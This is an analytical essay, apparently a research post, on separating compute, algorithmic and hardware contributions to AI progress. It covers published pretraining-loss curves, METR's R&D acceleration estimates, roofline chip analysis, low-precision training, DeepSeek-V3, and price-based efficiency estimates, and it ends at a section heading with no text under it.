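Economists have faced a version of this problem with machines and labour. Suppose firms use more machines per worker each year, and the share of income going to workers changes. Machines may be easy to substitute for workers with existing technology, or new technology may favour one of the two, which economists call biased technical change. *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) proved that a time series of output, inputs and prices for one economy can't determine both the ease of substitution and the bias, unless the researcher restricts in advance how technology may change. For almost any assumed ease of substitution, some history of technical change fits the data exactly.

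The theorem carries over well to a record of one company's best model each year. If new methods can both shift the scaling curve and change its slope, each year supplies only one point on a new curve, which isn't enough to determine its slope. Economists observe a slope each year as well as a point, because in a competitive market the rental price of a machine shows roughly what one more machine would add to output. The theorem holds even with this extra information, which AI companies' records lack.

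The theorem carries over less well to Ho's collection, which has many models in each year, and it doesn't apply to experiments in which a researcher chooses the method and the compute. It also doesn't rule out separating compute from algorithms with added assumptions. Economists often assume that technology improves at a constant rate, and the yearly terms in Ho's equation are based on the same assumption. This is reasonable, but part of the answer then comes from the assumption, which is least useful when the pace suddenly changes.

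### A sevenfold break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Such a change appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare models by this measure and build shared safety standards on it. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code, which the models hadn't seen in training.

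*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) expresses loss as log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct next token, averaged over every token in the test. In the post's example, "I really like chocolate", the model is given the first three words and the calculation uses the probability it assigns to "chocolate". GPT-4o, from 2024, scores 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761, or 47%.

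METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to past pretraining losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model from November, which has an even lower loss of 0.732. Under an ordinary scaling law, steady growth in effective compute removes a constant percentage of the excess loss each year, so the yearly drop should have been shrinking.

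METR is cautious about how much this implies about ability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article from 机器之心 about the analysis, reports that the acceleration could be anywhere from four to ten times, and that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, did not speed up nearly as much. The same reduction in loss doesn't seem to always produce the same gain in ability.

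The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI hasn't corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the slope before the break but couldn't have caused a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord is suspicious of the curve's shape more generally, and OpenAI admits that the test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break, and a drop this large would be a strange accident. But OpenAI may have put more code into its training data. Because the test consists of code, that would make this number fall faster than the loss on other text.

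### Resumed scaling, stored-up research and AI researchers

If the acceleration is real, it could have come from more compute, from a backlog of old ideas or from faster research.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines the first two. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers went on finding improvements that no large model used. A model with the internal name Spud, from about March 2026, then brought the stored-up work together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The gap of five or six months before GPT-6.2 left enough time for a larger training run on chips that had been waiting for one. gw faults METR for leaving out this explanation, which needs no faster research at all, and calls it the hypothesis to beat.

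The timing is consistent with improvements having accumulated unused. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was barely better on this measure. Averaged over the two and a half years since GPT-4o, the fall to 0.761 is about 0.057 a year, which is two and a half times the rate before the break and about a third of the rate after it. If improvements did accumulate this way, the average would be a better guide to the pace of research than either line in METR's fit.

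The third explanation is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up. The best evidence comes from a different company, Anthropic. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a METR team examined Anthropic's internal data, including data on training compute. The team estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

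Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The share attributed to AI also depends on which other inputs are counted. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) puts that share below half once growth in experiment compute is included.

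Reinforcement learning may also explain the speed-up at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on ECI in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models and long before coding agents were very useful. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, so perhaps it got the same benefit a year later. The causes of OpenAI's speed-up are also hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists heavier reinforcement learning, more compute used to answer questions and written-out reasoning, all of which arrived within a few months of one another.

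Reinforcement learning can't directly explain OpenAI's loss curve, because developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point as an objection to relying on loss. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of ECI, against GPT-4o's 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either and scored 137. The acceleration at OpenAI is in pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect, whereas METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic mainly in a quantity that reinforcement learning raises. Evidence about one acceleration is therefore poor evidence about the other.

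Estimates of how much AI has sped up research also depend on the split between compute and algorithms, which past records do not provide. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats effective compute as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra argues that if effective compute starts growing twice as fast while training compute grows as before, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency must have more than doubled, and suggests a factor of 2.5 to 3. If c is the old growth rate of training compute and a is that of algorithmic efficiency, both on a logarithmic scale, the new rate for algorithms must be 2(a + c) − c, or 2a + c. That is three times the old rate if algorithms used to contribute half of all progress, and five times if they contributed a quarter.

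Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that the Anthropic findings don't settle how much algorithmic gains depend on scale, since training runs could still grow while research sped up. Davidson treats METR's view that no bottleneck is in sight as weak evidence against such dependence.

### Why the loss curve can't settle it

Converting a fall in loss into a rise in effective compute requires knowing the scaling law's floor and exponent, and OpenAI has published neither. Its loss fell from 0.902 with o3, an early reasoning model, to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the exponent is 0.05, this implies that effective compute rose about 30-fold with a floor of zero, or about 5,600-fold with a floor of 0.5.

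Even if the 30-fold figure is right, it could mean 30 times the compute with unchanged methods, three times the compute with methods ten times as good, or the same compute with methods 30 times as good. These explanations lead to different predictions, but only about quantities that the curve doesn't show.

| Explanation | Training compute in 2026 | Loss at a fixed amount of compute | Later progress |
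|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed scaling | Jumps | Keeps falling at its old rate | Fast while budgets allow |
| Stored-up research | Grows as before | Drops once | Returns to its old rate |
| AI-assisted research | Grows as before | Falls faster | Stays fast or speeds up |

As the last column shows, time alone will provide some evidence, because a backlog eventually runs out. But after a year or two of waiting, the answer will have lost most of its value to a forecaster, and several of these things may be happening at once.

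### Anthropic's curve and its compute

On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve. The two companies test on different text, so their loss levels can't be compared, but changes in how fast the loss falls can. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet in 2024 and 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

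Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November model. The second rate may overstate recent progress, because a company has an internal model some time before it would release it. Fable 5.2, the best released model, has a loss of 0.237, which implies a fall of only 0.02 to 0.03 a year since April.

Anthropic's loss curve bends far less than OpenAI's. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's sevenfold break, Anthropic's curve should show a similar break, since METR found AI assistance to be very important there. This favours an explanation specific to OpenAI, such as gw's, for most of the break. A smaller contribution from AI assistance, perhaps a doubling at both companies, would fit both curves.

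Anthropic also disclosed an upper limit on the compute used to train most of its recent models, which OpenAI hadn't done. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the older Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms, and Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has come to dominate capability growth.

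Both can see the real numbers, and they are probably right about the direction. But the public figure proves less than they say, because it is only an upper limit on the training compute of unnamed models. McCandlish's statement would still be true if training compute had tripled over the year, from 3 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit also may not cover the largest models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that the limit includes post-training, and Vladimir Nesov points out in the replies that Mythos and Fable may well exceed it.

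The statement does weaken the assumption that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If it does, and therefore reaches the frontier with less compute, this closely matches Whitfill's second case, in which a regression on recent models would understate the contribution of compute and overstate algorithmic progress.

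### Experiments that would separate them

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would test resumed scaling almost immediately by showing whether compute jumped in early 2026. It wouldn't give the rate of algorithmic progress, though, because OpenAI changed its methods from one model to the next, so the 13 points would still form a single path of the kind that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez warned about.

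To find the slope, someone has to train the same method at several scales. Companies already do this when they use small runs to predict the loss of a large one. They also release models of several sizes together. Anthropic post-trained Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the same batch, starting from pretrained models of increasing size. If the four share a pretraining method, publishing the loss and training compute of each would show how much Anthropic's loss fell as compute increased in 2026, without comparing models from different years. A similar set from 2024 would show whether the slope had changed.

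Rerunning old methods at new scales is more expensive, but it is the only direct way to check a gain that researchers have so far extrapolated. If chips provide 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar per year, last four years and operate at half speed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $500,000 in hardware, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $50 million. A well-funded research institute could afford the smaller run, but the larger one would be a major expense for a model that everybody expects to perform poorly.

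Patel and Han used this design on a small scale. Their grid of recipes and datasets includes combinations missing from the historical record, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. Their largest runs were at least a million times smaller than the largest current ones, so the obvious next step is to repeat the grid with runs a few orders of magnitude larger.

Whitfill suggests that people who can't run experiments could look for events that change a developer's compute without changing the quality of its algorithms. A fire at a data centre or a delayed shipment of chips might qualify for a few months. Over a longer period, the shortage would also limit researchers' experiments and start to affect the algorithms.

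## How algorithms and chips are shaped to fit each other

Engineers write algorithms for the chips they have and design chips for the algorithms people use, so the hardware and algorithmic trends partly depend on each other. Multiplying FLOP per dollar by algorithmic efficiency overlooks this because it assumes that a FLOP is equally useful on every chip and for every algorithm.

### Why some FLOPs are worth more than others

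A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual chip for AI, has thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time. An algorithm whose steps must run one after another leaves most of them idle. A chip's speed also depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch numbers from its main memory. A chip can fetch and multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, with some loss of precision. A large model runs on many chips, so slow links between them can delay the whole computation.

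Engineers estimate the effect of memory bandwidth with the roofline model:

speed = the smaller of peak speed and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

where operations per byte is how much arithmetic the algorithm does on each byte it fetches. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists its bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second. Dividing one by the other shows that an algorithm has to do about 295 operations on every byte to keep the chip busy. For the A100, the previous generation, the figures are 312 trillion operations and 2.0 terabytes a second, so 156 operations per byte are enough.

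A model answering one user does far less than that. To produce each token, it reads all its parameters and does two operations (a multiplication and an addition) with each. At two bytes per parameter, that is one operation per byte, so an H100 runs at 3.35 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak. Serving many users together helps because the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them.

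| Chip and number format | Peak, trillion operations a second | Bandwidth, terabytes a second | Operations per byte needed | Tokens that must share each parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 2.0 | 156 | 156 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 295 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 | 295 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9,000 | 8 | 1,125 | 281 |

The operations needed per byte rose sevenfold from the A100 to the newer B200, but this overstates how quickly memory is becoming a problem, because shorter numbers also take up fewer bytes. The last column allows for this and has hardly changed since the H100. The same caution applies to the comparison in Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, where low-precision computing speed rose at least 56-fold and bandwidth 11-fold between the A100 and Nvidia's Rubin generation.

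How much faster new hardware is depends on the algorithm it runs. Going from an A100 to an H100 makes a job limited by arithmetic 3.2 times as fast, but one limited by memory bandwidth only 1.7 times as fast. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) rates chips by their memory and interconnect as well as their FLOP per second. By that measure, total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

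Links between chips can matter even more. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate how fast their company's mixture-of-experts model could generate text if communication were the only limit. The ceiling is 67 tokens a second with ordinary network cards, which carry 50 gigabytes a second, and about 1,200 with Nvidia's GB200 system, whose links carry 900 gigabytes a second. The model and its FLOP per token are the same in both cases, though nobody had tested the second figure.

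Buyers may value a chip for more than its FLOPs. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, complied with US export rules. Epoch AI estimates that it offers about a third of the H100's computing performance per dollar, yet buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it can generate text for a single user faster. Export controls also left Chinese buyers with few alternatives, so the sales don't prove that they preferred it.

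### The hardware lottery

If chips suit some algorithms better than others, they may also affect which algorithms researchers pursue. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Researchers take up an idea only once somebody has shown that it works, which requires hardware and software that run it well.
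2. Chipmakers build for uses that already make money, since a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop.
3. Most researchers can't influence chip design, so they work around whatever hardware exists.
4. Therefore a good idea that suits existing chips can beat a better one that doesn't.

Hooker adds that the problem gets worse as chips specialise in the operations that the winning ideas use.

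The history of neural networks supports the first step well. Researchers had most of the algorithms they needed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of what a neural network does. GPUs, developed for graphics and video games, turned out to be good at it. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

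Neural networks eventually won, so their case doesn't show that worse ideas beat better ones. Hooker suggests that capsule networks, a design for recognising images, may have lost out because they run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Nobody has shown that they would beat their rivals on more suitable chips, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

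A smaller but clearer case comes from DeepSeek, where Zhao and colleagues invented a logarithmic number format for sending data between chips. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats at the same length. But they dropped it because their GPUs had no circuit for the format and were slow at logarithms and exponentials, so converting the numbers could have added 50% to 100% overhead to communication.

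The third step is weaker than it was in 2020. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a response from language researchers, recommends that researchers develop algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, partly because this creates a market for the hardware. Large AI companies can go further. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote their 2025 paper partly to make requests of chipmakers.

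### Did the Transformer win the lottery?

Most of the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM comes from needing fewer FLOPs, although it is also an obvious candidate for a lottery winner because its work runs in parallel more easily. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the FLOP advantage to 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. They count operations, not time, so their comparison does not penalize the LSTM for leaving a chip idle, and any benefit the Transformer gets from suiting GPUs better is additional.

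The roofline model can roughly estimate that extra benefit. About half of an LSTM's multiplications involve its running memory and must happen one token at a time. If a developer trains on 64 texts side by side, the chip does about 64 of these operations for each byte of parameters it fetches. An H100 needs 295 to reach its peak speed, so it runs at 22% of peak during this half of the work, and the whole job takes 2.8 times as long as it would at full speed. Multiplying 77 by 2.8 gives a total advantage of about 216-fold, and better use of the chip accounts for a fifth of that on a logarithmic scale. If the FLOP advantage is instead 7.9-fold, as Gundlach and colleagues found at very small scale, better use of the chip accounts for a third of the total.

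These shares are approximate. Training on more texts at once or keeping the parameters in the chip's small, fast memory reduces the penalty. Starting thousands of short steps one after another increases it.

The penalty also grew with newer chips. Google trained the first Transformers on the P100, which did about 10.6 trillion 32-bit operations a second and had a memory bandwidth of 0.73 terabytes a second. It needed to process only 29 texts at once to run at full speed, so bandwidth wouldn't have slowed down an LSTM training on 64. On later chips, bandwidth would make the same LSTM take longer than it would at the chip's full speed, by a factor of 1.7 on an A100 and 2.8 on an H100. Chips became much less suitable for LSTMs after the LSTM had lost to the Transformer, which fits Hooker's point about specialisation better than the claim that hardware determined which architecture won.

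In the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the researchers calculated FLOPs by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each chip. These figures therefore measure chip time and can't settle the question. The 23-fold and 52-fold gains they reported in translation include any advantage from using GPUs better. That makes the larger gains that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for FLOPs alone look even more doubtful.

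### FlashAttention

Attention, the step in which a Transformer compares tokens, produces a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. Older programs wrote this table to the chip's main memory and read it back several times. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues released FlashAttention, which works through the table in blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory on the chip. It recalculates some values instead of storing them.

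On an A100, with a model the size of GPT-2, FlashAttention increased attention's arithmetic by 13%, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion floating-point operations, but cut its memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. This raised the ratio used in roofline analysis from 1.7 to 17 operations per byte, and attention ran 5.7 times as fast, taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

Researchers disagree about how to count FlashAttention. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as an improvement in time and energy that leaves FLOP efficiency unchanged. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) lists it as one of three methods that together gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.5. FlashAttention calculates the same result as standard attention, so it can't reduce the FLOPs a model needs to reach a given loss, and it can contribute to a gain only if "compute" means time on a chip.

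Later versions of FlashAttention show that software may need to be rewritten before it gets the full benefit of a new chip. FlashAttention-2 reached up to 73% of peak speed on the A100 but only about 35% on the H100. That is 228 and 346 trillion operations a second, so attention ran only 1.5 times as fast on a chip with 3.2 times the peak speed. FlashAttention-3, released in July 2024, almost two years after the H100, used the chip's ability to fetch data while calculating. It reached 740 trillion operations a second, 3.2 times the A100's figure, which matches the gain in peak speed.

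Chip designers have also adapted their hardware to attention. Nvidia's GB300 calculates exponentials, which attention needs in large numbers, twice as fast as the chip before it.

### Training with shorter numbers

Halving the number of bits per number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, provided the chip has circuits for the shorter format. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* shows that the A100 had no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, while the H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations a second.

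Training with 8-bit numbers takes some care because each can represent only 256 different values, so one unusually large number in a group can leave too little precision for the rest. DeepSeek's engineers divided the numbers into small blocks, such as 128 values in a row, and gave each block its own scale. They also found that the H800, the version of the H100 they were using, keeps only 13 fractional bits when it adds up 8-bit products. They compensated by moving partial sums to slower, more precise circuits, which takes extra time.

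In tests on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters, 8-bit training came within 0.25% of 16-bit training. If that difference is in loss and the scaling exponent is 0.05, about 5% more compute would make up for it. Switching to 8-bit numbers would then multiply effective compute by about 1.9 on an H100 but provide no gain on an A100. Because the gain depends on the chip, a single figure for algorithmic efficiency can't describe it.

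Zhao and colleagues asked chipmakers for more precise sums and for circuits that apply the block scales directly. Nvidia's Blackwell generation already has such circuits. Nvidia announced Blackwell before DeepSeek-V3 came out, so DeepSeek's request can't have caused the change. More likely, chip designers and model developers were responding to the same problem.

Blackwell chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers. In 2025 Nvidia researchers used 4-bit numbers to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss was within 1% of an 8-bit version's for most of the run and about 1.5% higher at the end. With the same exponent of 0.05, making up that 1.5% takes about 35% more compute. If every operation ran twice as fast, 4-bit training would reach the same loss about 1.5 times as fast as 8-bit training, which is a smaller gain than the increase in the chip's peak speed.

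### DeepSeek-V3 and the restricted chip

Export rules led DeepSeek to design V3 for Nvidia's H800. The chip does 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100, but Nvidia cut the speed of the links between neighbouring chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight.

A mixture-of-experts model puts heavy demand on the links between chips because it sends each token to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it. DeepSeek-V3 picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and in the setup Zhao and colleagues describe, the experts are split into eight groups of 32, with one group per server. Data moves about four times slower between servers than within one, so the engineers restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once for each server and is then copied over the faster internal links to the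 chips that need it. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers. The chip's shortcomings thus shaped the model's design by limiting which experts can work together on a token.

The engineers also avoided splitting individual matrices across chips during training, because that relies heavily on the links Nvidia had slowed down. Even so, up to 20 of each chip's 132 processors had to move data instead of doing the model's arithmetic.

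Josephson compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million chip-hours with the 30.8 million that Meta used for its dense model Llama 3.1 405B, and attributes the difference to algorithmic improvements, including shorter numbers. Zhao and colleagues put the training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model, and both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 therefore used about a tenth of the FLOPs and an eleventh of the chip-hours, so the reduction in chip-hours was only slightly larger than the reduction in FLOPs.

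Almost all the saving came from needing fewer FLOPs, mainly through mixture-of-experts. DeepSeek averaged roughly 370 trillion operations a second per chip and Meta about 345 trillion, although DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work and Meta used 16-bit ones. The faster arithmetic and careful networking seem to have done little more than offset the difficulty of running a mixture-of-experts model on slow links, but without them DeepSeek would probably have lost some of what it saved in FLOPs.

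### Counting the same gain twice

A developer could retrain a model on the same H100s and change only the number format, from 16-bit to 8-bit. In the ideal case, the chips would do twice as many operations a second and the model would reach the same loss after the same number of operations. Training would cost half as much, so the true gain would be a factor of two.

The amount of computation a forecaster records depends on the unit. The forecaster can count every operation equally, as in a FLOP count, or count bit-operations, so that two 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation.

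| | Algorithmic gain measured per FLOP | Algorithmic gain measured per bit-operation |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware measured in FLOP per dollar** | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| **Hardware measured in bit-operations per dollar** | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The gain from 8-bit training appears as hardware progress if a forecaster measures both hardware and algorithms in FLOPs, and as algorithmic progress if the forecaster measures both in bit-operations. The total is right in either case. Measuring hardware in FLOPs and algorithms in bit-operations counts the gain twice, and the reverse combination misses it entirely. Measuring algorithms in chip-hours or dollars has the same effect here as measuring them in bit-operations, because 8-bit training halves all three.

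Forecasts based on current figures could miss the gain from lower-precision numbers. Epoch AI measures its 1.49-fold yearly chip trend in bit-operations, while most studies of pretraining measure algorithmic progress in FLOPs. If developers moved completely from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers over four years, with no loss of quality, multiplying these two trends would miss a factor of four, or 1.4-fold a year, which is nearly as much as the chip trend.

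### Taking hardware out of falling AI prices

The same problem affects studies that estimate algorithmic progress from the price of using AI. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell from April 2024 to November 2025. They used open-weight models, which any company can download and serve, because competition should keep their prices close to cost. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell 4.6-fold a year. They divided this by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining 3.2-fold to algorithms.

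They divide by 1.43 because they assume hardware gets 30% cheaper each year. According to the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite, performance per dollar improves by 30%, which would make the divisor 1.3 and the algorithmic gain 3.5. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49, the gain would be 3.1. These differences are small compared with the 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8, but that interval reflects only uncertainty in the price trend, not in the divisor.

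Dividing by the wrong kind of hardware progress could cause a larger error. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory and 1.4 times the bandwidth. According to Nvidia figures quoted by GMI Cloud, it can serve one Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast. A price study that measures hardware in FLOPs would attribute that improvement to algorithms. By Li's figures, capacity for running agents grew 1.8 times as much as 8-bit compute in one year. If hardware for serving models had outpaced the divisor by that much in 2024 and 2025, the algorithmic gain would be only 1.8-fold a year.

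Number formats could have a similar effect. If the divisor compares chips at a fixed format, and providers halved the number of bits they used per number once during the study's 19 months, that change alone would account for a 1.5-fold gain a year. The algorithmic gain would then be 2.1-fold. This correction overlaps with the previous one, so applying both would be wrong.

Gundlach and colleagues support their estimate with a separate study of energy efficiency, which found a 3.1-fold gain after controlling for hardware. But that gain covers the two years from 2023 to 2025. It comes to about 1.8-fold a year, which agrees better with the lower figures.

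The price trend is even less certain than the hardware correction. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of a given score falls 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that a price index adjusted for model quality falls by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. Dividing each by 1.43 to correct for hardware gives algorithmic progress of about 9-fold a year from the first estimate and 1.5-fold from the second.

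| Price measure | Fall per year | Left after dividing by 1.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, five benchmarks | 13× | 9.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value open models | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted index | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all open models | 1.2× | 0.85× |

Taken literally, the last row would mean that algorithms got worse. The first row includes changes in profit margins, so it isn't a rate of algorithmic progress. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for new performance. Zhu shows that such indexes are fragile. When benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data are left out, the ranking of models hardly changes, but the index moves by 0.49 log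 points a year, more than the entire hardware correction of 0.36.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 3.2-fold figure half the weight in an estimate of efficiency progress and treats its closeness to the pretraining rate as a sign that the two agree. That is weak confirmation, because another equally defensible hardware measure could lower the 3.2-fold figure to about twofold.

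### Gains that carry over to other chips

Many algorithmic gains don't depend much on the chip. A method that reaches the same loss with fewer matrix multiplications saves work on nearly every AI chip, because nearly all of them are good at multiplying matrices. Better training data also helps on any hardware. DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence for Hernandez and Brown's view that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, since it kept nearly all of its tenfold saving in FLOPs on chips with much slower links.

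DeepSeek's models also ran on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026, so a design fitted closely to one company's hardware could move to another's. This is limited evidence that such designs move easily, because DeepSeek had prepared for the move. It announced in August 2025 that it had chosen the 8-bit format in its V3.1 model for the next generation of Chinese chips. Serving a finished model is also easier than training one, and we can't tell just from the models running on Ascend how much speed they lost or how much engineering the move took.

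Where figures exist, a poor fit between software and chip typically halves performance. FlashAttention-2 ran on an H100 at about half the speed later achieved on that chip, and GMI Cloud reports that two identical H100 clusters can differ twofold in output because of the software that runs the model. Epoch AI's trends combine to give 16-fold yearly growth in effective compute, so a factor of two equals about three months of growth. That error is tolerable in a forecast of the largest models on mainstream chips.

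The gap between specified and actual speedup could be much larger for a new kind of algorithm. An algorithm that does only one operation on each byte it fetches would have sped up 1.7-fold with the move to the H100, rather than the 3.2-fold on the specification sheet, and would still leave more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

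## How efficiency, spending and chip prices move one another

A better algorithm changes how much companies want to spend on compute, and their spending changes its price. A forecast that multiplies three fixed growth rates leaves out both effects.

### When cheaper capability raises spending

Suppose a new algorithm makes an AI service three times cheaper. Customers will use more of it, but they may or may not spend more in total. That depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the price falls by a factor of g, total spending changes by a factor of

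g^(ε − 1).

If the price falls to a third, spending falls by 42% when the elasticity of demand is 0.5, stays the same when it is 1, and rises by 73% when it is 1.5. Economists call the case where elasticity exceeds 1 the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it in 1865.

Cheaper chips and better algorithms have different effects on how much compute people buy. At an elasticity of 0.5, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency cuts both spending and the number of FLOP bought by 42%. A threefold fall in chip prices also cuts spending by 42%, but buyers get 73% more FLOP because each dollar buys three times as many.

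In early 2025 Epoch AI argued that algorithmic progress would raise spending on compute for two reasons. Better algorithms make large training runs more attractive because the resulting models will be more capable. Cheaper AI services also let companies replace other things they pay for, above all human labour. About 60% of US GDP goes to workers and about 0.6% to computing hardware, so AI that could do everybody's job might justify a hundredfold rise in the hardware share.

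The argument has two stated exceptions. If deep learning stops improving and AI stays at the level of chatbots, greater efficiency will mostly make chatbots cheaper. Spending would also fall if nearly everyone who wants AI already has it. Something like this happened with ordinary computing, where costs fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000, then shrank relative to the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper.

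The scaling laws Epoch AI cites for the first of its two reasons aren't enough to support it. If a developer earns the same extra amount from every tenfold increase in effective compute, then 1% more effective compute always brings in the same extra revenue and costs 1% of the budget. The most profitable budget is therefore the same however good the algorithms are. Spending rises with efficiency only if each tenfold increase earns more than the one before. If revenue rose in proportion to the fall in pretraining loss, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a threefold gain in efficiency would lower the most profitable budget by about 5%.

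So the disagreement is mainly about how much the next improvement in AI is worth. A model that can do a whole job may be worth far more than one that can do half of it, which favours Epoch AI's view as long as capabilities keep improving.

### Spending since the DeepSeek shock

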